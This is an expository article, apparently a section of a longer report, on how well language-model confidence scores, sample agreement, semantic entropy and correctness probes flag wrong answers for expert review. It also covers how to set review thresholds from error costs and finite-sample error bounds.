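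The average for mathematics probably overstates how well the combination works. It gives equal weight to three tasks, one of which has only 60 AIME problems. On those problems, the combined score with two samples beat a single stated confidence by 0.23, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 on the two large mathematics tasks. gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of the AIME problems, so its AUROC there depends on how the score ranked two or three errors. Without AIME, the combined score in mathematics averages 0.816, close to the 0.802 for other sciences.

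Long reasoning seems to make agreement between samples a weaker signal of correctness. When Del and colleagues set gpt-oss-20b to reason briefly, agreement separated right from wrong answers much better than when the model reasoned at length, even with the same total number of tokens. Althoubi (2026) offers a likely reason in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters, and in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

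### Law, history and other professional questions

In law, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.574, and eight samples raised it only to 0.594. With eight samples, agreement reached 0.668 and the combined score reached 0.681. In history, the AUROC rose from 0.636 for the initial stated confidence to 0.716 for the final combined score. The models also made more mistakes in these subjects, answering 47% of questions correctly in law and 61% in history. Reviewers would therefore have more errors to find and a less accurate ranking to guide them.

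Difficulty alone doesn't explain the weak results. The models were right on only 62% of philosophy questions and 65% of a set of graduate-level science questions, yet a single stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.717 and 0.746 on them. The highest AUROCs, between 0.78 and 0.79, were in engineering, business, mathematics and chemistry. This may be partly because many questions in those subjects involve calculations that a model can check as it works, but Del and colleagues didn't test this.

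A larger benchmark of professional questions also produced low scores. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran six open reasoning models on about 52,000 clinical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. They compared stated confidence with more than ten programs they had trained to predict errors from a model's reasoning or internal activations. The best method, a classifier that read the full reasoning text, had an average AUROC of 0.672.

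Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between that result and the one from Del and colleagues. Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, compared with 60,000 for Del and colleagues, so some models may have reached the limit before finishing. They also tested their classifiers on different datasets from the ones they trained them on, which is harder but realistic for an organisation that has no answer key for its own questions.

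### Small models that are always 99% sure

The same request for a confidence can produce a useless score. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. On factual questions its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but 68% of its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80%. The AUROC was 0.47. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, scored between 0.47 and 0.52.

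Repeated sampling still worked on Apple's model. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia questions and 0.789 on school mathematics, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for stated confidence. The model's answers varied more when it was wrong, but its stated confidence hardly changed.

When Pandey and colleagues accepted only the trivia answers on which the samples agreed well enough, accuracy rose from 43% to 83%, but the rule accepted just 28% of the answers. In a review system, experts would have to check the other 72%, and about one in six of the answers that skipped review would still be wrong. The test used only 103 questions, so these percentages are rough.

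The wrong answers also looked much like the right ones. The team took about 3,000 answers that the model had given confidently and recorded 15 visible features of each, such as length, hedging words and readability. A classifier trained on those features separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of just 0.55.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that five other small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, were extremely overconfident. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions that also supplied most of the tasks for Del and colleagues. The models were right on 16% to 29% of the questions, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher. The gap stayed large when the researchers changed the wording of the request and asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

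Gemma-3-4B answered about 16% of the questions correctly, but its average stated confidence was about 94%. For 1,000 answers, its scores would imply about 60 errors when there were more than 840, so they would be useless for estimating how many errors escaped review. This result measures calibration and doesn't show how well the scores rank answers.

Token-probability confidence was better calibrated on the same questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.085, compared with 0.625 for stated confidence. Overconfidence was worst on the tasks where the models were least accurate. On easier tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, neither score was consistently better calibrated.

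### Agents that take different routes

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a search engine. Its runs can differ in the steps it takes as well as in its final answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, asked whether that variation reveals errors. Four models attempted each of 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Each question required combining facts from several passages, and the agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or give a final answer.

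The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten runs of each question. A model was right 82% to 87% of the time when its ten runs followed at most two different sequences, but only 41% to 65% of the time when they followed four or more.

For each of four models, Mehta reports the AUROC of the consistency measure that best predicted errors. For Gemini 3 Pro (0.78), that measure was a count of action sequences. For Llama 3.1 70B (0.71), GPT-5 (0.69) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.62), it was the entropy of the final answers. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results probably makes all four figures a little too high.

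Stated confidence did much worse on these agents. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their answers from 0 to 100 after each run, on 100 of the questions with five runs each:

| Model | Consistency across runs | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

Adding stated confidence didn't help here, though it helped a great deal in the tests by Del and colleagues. Two signals are worth combining only if each carries information about errors, and these agents' stated confidence carried almost none.

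Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, with 54% to 62% of questions accepted. For Gemini, the same rule raised accuracy by only about one point, from 72% to 73%. When Gemini was wrong, its runs differed far more in their routes to the answer than in the answer itself, so comparing only the final answers would have missed most of the signal.

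Much of the signal reflects how hard a question is. Mehta estimated difficulty from how often all four models got a question right. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between varied routes and lower accuracy remained fairly strong for Gemini (−0.49), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and disappeared for Claude. A signal that only tracks difficulty is still useful for a review queue, because hard questions produce more errors. But such a signal won't help much when all the questions are about equally hard, as they may be in a specialist's daily work.

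### Size, training or the questions?

Stated confidence was useful in the tests by Del and colleagues and close to worthless in those by Pandey and colleagues and by Mehta. Model size doesn't explain the difference well. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but their stated confidence scored only 0.55 and 0.52 when they worked as agents, while DeepSeek's scored between 0.69 and 0.78 in the three subject areas. DeepSeek's also scored higher than Qwen3-30B-A3B's in all three, although the Qwen model uses only part of its network for each token.

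Training to reason has better support as an explanation. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5 models they were built from, which had 7 or 32 billion parameters. Over ten datasets and three ways of asking, stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably after the reasoning training in five of the six. At least two of those five had learned from examples of worked reasoning, without reinforcement learning.

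How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the questions, even for a single model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, a model without reasoning training, on trivia questions that it answered in its own words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested the same model on multiple-choice questions, along with three other models that answered without written reasoning. None of the four had an AUROC above 0.68 for stated confidence. The multiple-choice questions were also harder, so the drop can't be attributed to the format alone.

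No study has varied model size, training and questions separately, so an organisation can't predict from a model's name how well its stated confidence will rank answers. Results for one generation of a model may also not carry over to the next. Dai and Wang measured 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and Mehta measured 0.55 for GPT-5, but Dai and Wang used easier questions and no tools. None of these studies covers the strongest models in use at the end of 2026.

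### The length of the reasoning

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. Devic and colleagues tested the number of tokens in the reasoning as a confidence score, treating shorter reasoning as more confident. This score requires no extra samples and no change to the prompt. On average, its AUROC was within 0.02 to 0.03 of that for stated confidence.

The two scores pick out partly different errors, so the team added them together. Because one is a percentage and the other a number of tokens, they first put both on a common scale:

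$$\text{score}=\frac{c-\bar c}{\sigma_c}-\frac{\ell-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning, and the bars and sigmas are the averages and standard deviations over a batch of answers. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in two answers, one after 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the other after 9,000. They tie on stated confidence, but ranking by the sum puts the second first in line for review. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the sum did better than either part alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Computing it requires a batch of earlier answers for the averages and standard deviations, but no answer key.

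Hard questions take longer to answer, and some training methods reward long wrong answers, but length remained a signal after Devic and colleagues adjusted for both. They attribute the signal largely to tokens such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model had several likely ways to continue. Counting how often the single most uncertain of these tokens appeared worked well as a score by itself.

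Devic and colleagues found almost no length signal in the models without reasoning training and concluded that the training creates it. Althoubi reproduced their result on multiple-choice questions, but on open-ended mathematics he found that length worked equally well with Qwen3's reasoning switched on or off. The highest AUROC for length in his study, 0.965 on one benchmark, came from a model with no reasoning training. He attributes the difference to the answer format rather than to the training. A model that has to work out a number usually writes down its steps even without reasoning training, but without that training it may write very little when answering a multiple-choice question.

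The results from Apple's model fit his account. Its response length had an AUROC of 0.680 on school mathematics and 0.513 on trivia, where there was little to work out.

Length is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong answer had 1.33 to 4.79 times as many tokens as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the lengths of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Typical lengths also differ between models, so a cut-off of 5,000 tokens that suits one model could send nearly every answer from another to reviewers.

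Other researchers look for signals in the reasoning itself. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* tracks how token uncertainty rises or falls as the model reasons. The shape of that curve predicted correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on school mathematics and logic puzzles. *SELFDOUBT* compares how often a model hedges with how often it checks its own work. When Pandey and colleagues tried that ratio on Apple's model, it added no predictive value beyond response length.

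### What stated confidence tracks

Stated confidence is supposed to estimate the chance that an answer is right. The two studies of Gemma also compared it with what the model later did with its answer.

In the trivia experiment, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. Later it saw each answer again and judged whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence and token-probability confidence were about equally good at predicting whether the answer was actually correct, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Adding stated confidence to token probabilities raised the AUROC for predicting the model's later verdict from 0.668 to 0.832. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.737.

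So stated confidence contains information about the model's judgement of its own answer that the token probabilities lack. But Gemma judged leniently, approving 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its right ones. At its accuracy of 75.5%, if only rejected answers went to experts, they would review about 93 of every 1,000. About 78 of those would be wrong, which is an efficient use of reviewers' time, but about 167 other errors would reach users unchecked.

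In Kumaran's later experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence before being told about the next step. It then chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The experiment tested eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 in their reasoning modes, on questions that ranged from factual recall to expert-level problems.

Kumaran calculated how well stated confidence predicted the choice and how well it predicted correctness for every combination of model, dataset and prompt. Over 46 combinations, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token-probability confidence showed no such gap. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, it also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

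A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, however often the ratings are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain and tested the remainder. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence partly measures how ready a model is to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

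The argument assumes that token probabilities are a good measure of the evidence for an answer, but they are a much weaker measure once a model writes out its reasoning. In the reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Althoubi found that with Qwen3-8B's reasoning switched on, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be wrong. The gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness still appeared in 15 of 16 combinations for reasoning models, but its cause is less certain for these models.

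For a review queue, a model's readiness to commit to an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In Kumaran's study, models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination, but by at most 26 percentage points. A yes-or-no signal with a gap of that size has an AUROC of only 0.63. Stated confidence exceeded 0.63 in some combinations, reaching 0.77 at best, so it carries some information about correctness beyond the model's decision to commit.

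## Why are some wrong answers given with full confidence and full agreement?

Repeated sampling estimates how often a model gives each answer. It doesn't compare any of those answers with the facts. If a policy model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that ten samples all contain it is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, at least nine of ten samples will agree on it about 91% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't help reveal the error, because a model that gives the right answer 95% of the time would produce the same figures. With 100 samples, agreement has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 0.95, so the extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats itself.

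Sampling does reveal errors when the model is guessing. If it picks among five answers with equal probability, ten samples will be unanimous about once in two million questions. At least eight of the ten will agree about once in 2,600 questions.

Semantic entropy was designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change the answer. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C on one run, which is right, and KRAS G12D on the next. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors with other causes, such as misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, which can recur in every sample.

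### How common repeated errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave repeated errors a strict definition. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then compared how well confidence scores separated right answers from each kind of error. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions, on trivia and science:

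| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing at flagging these errors, because an error repeated in every sample has the lowest possible entropy. A correct answer can at best tie with it, and looks less reliable whenever its own samples vary in meaning. P(True) is still somewhat useful, perhaps because the model judges an answer instead of producing it again.

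Larger models don't seem to make fewer of these errors. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. Sending experts only the answers with less than 80% agreement would therefore mean reviewing 23% of answers and catching about 29% of the errors, compared with 23% of the errors if the same number of answers were chosen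 at random.

The participants wrote their own prompts, so one unlucky wording doesn't explain all the errors. For 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement, but no more than 30% of the samples were correct. Ding acknowledges that some of those questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. GPT-4.1 is also an older model that answered without a separate reasoning stage.

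Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content under every order for only 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Repeating a question 50 times with the options in the same order doesn't reveal this dependence.

### Why a model repeats a mistake

Researchers haven't settled what causes repeated errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that they come from widespread misconceptions in the training data, or from biases that later training introduces. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge.

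Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often with written reasoning rests on a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are the same. If *n* samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six samples are wrong, and four give the answer 40 while two give 7. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average index for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.30 with reasoning off to 0.49 with it on. Reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that were difficult in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

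Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average across the models and benchmarks. An organisation that switches reasoning on should therefore have fewer errors to find, but agreement may be a poorer guide to them. On four benchmarks, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model when reasoning was switched on, and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's range of answers further.

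### The lowest error rate that entropy can reach

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied how these errors affect a system that accepts only low-entropy answers. They tested four small models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (questions based on biomedical research abstracts) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical questions made open-ended). Each model answered every question once for grading and ten more times to calculate semantic entropy.

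When Qwen3 4B answered the TriviaQA questions, many of its answers had a semantic entropy of zero. These included both right and wrong answers, which no entropy threshold can separate.

If 680 of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example have zero entropy and 80 of those are wrong, the other 320 contain the remaining 120 of the 200 errors. Even if experts reviewed all 320 and corrected every error they found, 11.8% of the 680 answers accepted without review would still be wrong. A stricter threshold can't lower that rate, because entropy can't be less than zero. Accepting a random half of the 680 would halve the coverage and leave the expected error rate at 11.8%.

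Phillips and colleagues call this limit a *risk floor*. When Ministral 8B answered the BioASQ questions, filtering by the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly all the answers.

To measure how far such a system misses its target, the team defined *target calibration error* (TCE). The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a target error rate α, such as 5%.
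2. On practice questions with known answers, find the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping their error rate at or below α.
3. Apply that threshold to new questions and measure the actual error rate among the accepted answers, $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$.

TCE is the average gap between the actual rate and the target, over targets from 5% to 30%:

$$\text{TCE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\bigl[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\bigr]$$

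Suppose targets of 5%, 15% and 25% lead to actual error rates of 14%, 17% and 24%. The gaps are 9, 2 and 1 percentage points, so the TCE, which is their average, is 0.04. Despite this seemingly small TCE, an organisation that needed the 5% target would get nearly three times as many errors as it had planned for. TCE also penalises error rates below the target, although few organisations would object to fewer errors.

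### Adding a correctness probe

A *correctness probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. Phillips and colleagues trained theirs on 700 questions from each set, with each answer labelled right or wrong. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A second small classifier then combines the probe's prediction with the entropy score.

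The probe gave different scores to answers that tied at zero entropy, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Share of answers right | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

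The combination helped Qwen and Gemma but did slightly worse than entropy alone for Llama and Ministral. Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the signals generally improves results, but their detailed figures support this less well for semantic entropy than for scores that need less computation. Adding the probe to a score based on token probabilities raised the AUROC in ten of the 12 pairings of model and question set. Adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in five and reduced the TCE in five. Each test used only about 150 questions, so many of the small differences could be due to chance.

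The probe was least reliable on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly. For Ministral, adding it to semantic entropy cut the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628 and raised the TCE from 0.196 to 0.532. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right. But adding the probe also raised Qwen's TCE on BioASQ, where the questions were easier, from 0.197 to 0.389. A very high TCE doesn't always mean that many errors got through, because the team substituted the model's overall error rate when a system accepted no answers.

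Tan and colleagues also trained probes, which beat the other single-model scores on repeated errors. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probes' AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied. When the test questions came from a different dataset, the AUROC on repeated errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

A probe requires access to the model's activations and labelled answers. Expert review produces labels, but if experts review only answers flagged for low confidence, few of the labelled answers will be confidently wrong. The probe would then have few examples of the errors it is meant to catch.

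### Committing early to a wrong line of reasoning

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these errors within a single piece of reasoning. They measured how uncertain a model was about each token and trained a classifier to predict from those measurements whether the final answer would be wrong. They compared predictions based on the first 128 to 2,048 tokens with predictions based on the full text.

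In 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set, some early portion of the text predicted failure better than the full text. The team calls these cases *committed failures*, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early and later tokens only weaken the prediction. The *commitment point* is the length at which prediction is best. In the other nine combinations, which the team calls *persistent uncertainty*, the full text predicted failure best or about as well as any shorter portion.

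The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is modest. Thoria and colleagues report that the early portion did better in all 14 committed cases, but they had classified those cases as committed partly because the early portion did better. In most of them, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

They also tested whether the uncertainty in one answer adds anything to agreement among 15. They used PR-AUC, which summarises what share of flagged answers are wrong as the system flags more. Flagging answers at random would score about the model's error rate. For three models on GPQA Diamond, the single-answer signal scored about 0.42 and agreement about 0.78. Combining them added 0.026 to 0.045, and the margin of error for each gain included zero.

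The gain from the single-answer signal was smallest for Gemma4-31B, the only one of the three models whose failures involve early commitment to a wrong approach. If early commitment causes a model to repeat its mistakes, the gain should have been largest there. But a model could commit early to a different wrong approach in each run, and checking agreement between runs would still expose the error.

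### Errors that show up when other models answer

When one model gets a question wrong every time, other models often give different answers. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used this disagreement to test what a model's own samples miss. They compared answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summarisation.

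Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ their average similarity to the other models' answers. The uncertainty within the model is $1-s_{\text{self}}$, and the disagreement between models is $s_{\text{self}}-s_{\text{cross}}$. The total is

$$(1-s_{\text{self}})+(s_{\text{self}}-s_{\text{cross}})=1-s_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.40 to other models' answers, the uncertainty estimated from its own answers is only 0.02, but the total uncertainty is 0.60. The total doesn't depend on how similar the model's answers are to each other, because that term cancels out.

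Hamidieh and colleagues then looked at the 5% of cases where the model's own answers varied least. In this group, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. The difference was smaller where the model's own answers varied more.

The total also ranked answers better with the same number of samples. Two answers from each of five models gave a higher average AUROC than ten answers from one model on every task, with a gain of 0.15 on questions that required combining several facts. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but misconceptions that the models share would also reduce the gain.

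These results show that a model's own samples can lack evidence of an error when other sources have it. It is less clear how often other models provide that evidence. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. On 15 of 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those, about twice as many as expected by chance. The difference is probably partly due to GPQA having only four options per question, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong.

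Nearly all models share some errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 17.

Choosing a second model from another developer may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If each model accepts a share *p* of the false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

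$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the correlation between their errors is 0.26, and 9.8% when it is 0.36. In one test, which used a probe to read the models' judgements from their activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

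### What this does to a review queue

A confidence trigger sends experts the questions where the model is guessing and skips those it answers wrongly with confidence. This is why random review would sometimes have caught more of the confident errors than the trigger in the financial tests in *Confidently Wrong*.

The skipped errors can also do more harm. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, about 95 of every 100 people who ask it will receive that answer. Anyone who asks again to check will probably get the same answer, and a high confidence score beside it gives them even less reason to doubt it.

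The review records contain only answers that the trigger selected, so experts could correct every error in the queue for months without learning how many confident errors had reached users. To find those errors, an organisation also has to check some high-confidence answers, using random audits or evidence from outside the policy model.

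## How is a score turned into a review rule, and what can be guaranteed?

To turn a confidence score into a review rule, someone has to choose a cut-off. The choice can depend on what reviews and errors cost, on how many answers experts have time to review, or on the highest error rate the organisation will accept.

### Weighing a review against an error

Let $c$ be the cost of a review, $C$ the cost of an error that nobody catches, and $p$ the chance that an answer is right. Assume for now that reviewers correct every mistake. A review then costs $c$ whether or not the answer was right. Skipping it costs nothing if the answer is right and $C$ if it is wrong, which averages $(1-p)C$. The review is worth its cost when

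$$(1-p)\,C > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{c}{C}$$

If an uncaught error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. With reviews at €10 and errors at €40, skipping the review costs €12 on average for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, and €4 for one with a 90% chance. The scheme by Wu and colleagues gave a threshold of 80% for a loss of four units because abstaining under it also gives up the one unit that a right answer would have earned.

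The rule comes from C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decide when to reject an input instead of classifying it. Researchers now call this the *reject option*, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version.

Miscalibration changes the rule's decision only when it moves an answer across the threshold, so the rule doesn't require an exact probability for every answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

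In the running example, 200 answers score 0.60 and 800 score 0.95, but only 45% of the first group and 88.75% of the second are right. A threshold of 75% sends the 200 lower-scoring answers to experts, and it would send the same ones if the scores were accurate. Those reviews cost €2,000 and the 90 missed errors among the other 800 answers cost €3,600, for a total of €5,600. Reviewing nothing would cost €8,000 and reviewing everything €10,000.

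If an error costs €100 instead, the threshold rises to 90%. The 800 answers still skip review because they score 0.95, but their true accuracy is below the threshold. The total cost is now €11,000, €1,000 more than reviewing everything.

### What a constant bias does

If every score is 0.10 too high, a cut-off of 75% works like a cut-off of 65%. Answers with a 65% to 75% chance of being right skip a review they should have had. At 65%, skipping a €10 review costs €14 on average. The loss grows with the cost of an error. If an error costs €1,000, the right cut-off is 99%, but the bias effectively lowers it to 89%, where skipping a €10 review costs €110 on average.

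If every score is 0.10 too low, experts review answers with up to an 85% chance of being right. When an error costs €40, a €10 review of one of these answers can prevent as little as €6 of expected losses.

An organisation can correct for a constant bias of known size by moving the cut-off by the same amount, but the bias may differ between kinds of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class. A company whose model is overconfident about law but not chemistry could likewise set a higher cut-off for legal questions.

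Another remedy is to fit a correction to answers that experts have already marked right or wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared several corrections. *Platt scaling* converts a stated confidence $s$ to log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\hat s=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

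Temperature scaling, another common correction, only divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can lower a confidence of 95% towards 50% but never below 50%. That isn't enough for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.631 before correction, 0.283 after temperature scaling and 0.060 after Platt scaling.

Neither method reorders the scores, so a ranked queue stays the same except where scores become tied. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the data, can create ties by merging neighbouring scores. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3.

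### A fixed budget or a fixed error rate

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set a threshold without assigning a numerical penalty to errors. One fixes the coverage and minimises the error rate among accepted answers. The other fixes the highest tolerable error rate and maximises coverage.

If coverage is fixed at 80%, experts review the other 20% of answers. Choosing those answers requires only a ranking, so a bias that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't affect which ones are reviewed. But the number of reviews stays the same when the model makes more errors. If the next 1,000 questions are harder and the model gets 400 wrong, experts who review 200 answers will leave at least 200 errors uncorrected.

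Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set a target error rate because the harm from mistakes and unnecessary handovers is often hard to quantify. Their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it isn't obvious how much weight to give each.

To meet a target error rate, an organisation needs a *calibration set*, a sample of questions from its normal workload for which it knows whether the model's answers are right. It uses this set to pick the score threshold that accepts the most answers without review while meeting the target, as Phillips and colleagues did with their practice questions. The scores only have to rank the answers by how likely they are to be right, because the organisation measures the error rates on the calibration set.

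But the measured error rate can be low by luck. If 100 accepted answers contain one mistake, the measured rate is 1%. A system with a true error rate of 3% would do at least that well nearly one time in five.

### Why an error rate below 1% takes 299 clean answers

A finite-sample bound allows for this luck. Suppose experts check $n$ accepted answers and find $k$ mistakes. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the error rate $b$ at which so few mistakes would turn up with a probability of only $\delta$:

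$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the true error rate is below $b$ with 95% confidence. When experts find no mistakes, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$. To certify an error rate below 1%, the sample must be large enough that a system with a 1% error rate would rarely pass:

$$0.99^{298}\approx 0.0500^{+}\qquad\qquad 0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495$$

With no mistakes, 298 accepted answers give a value just above 0.05, so at least 299 are needed. One mistake raises that minimum to 473, and two raise it to 628.

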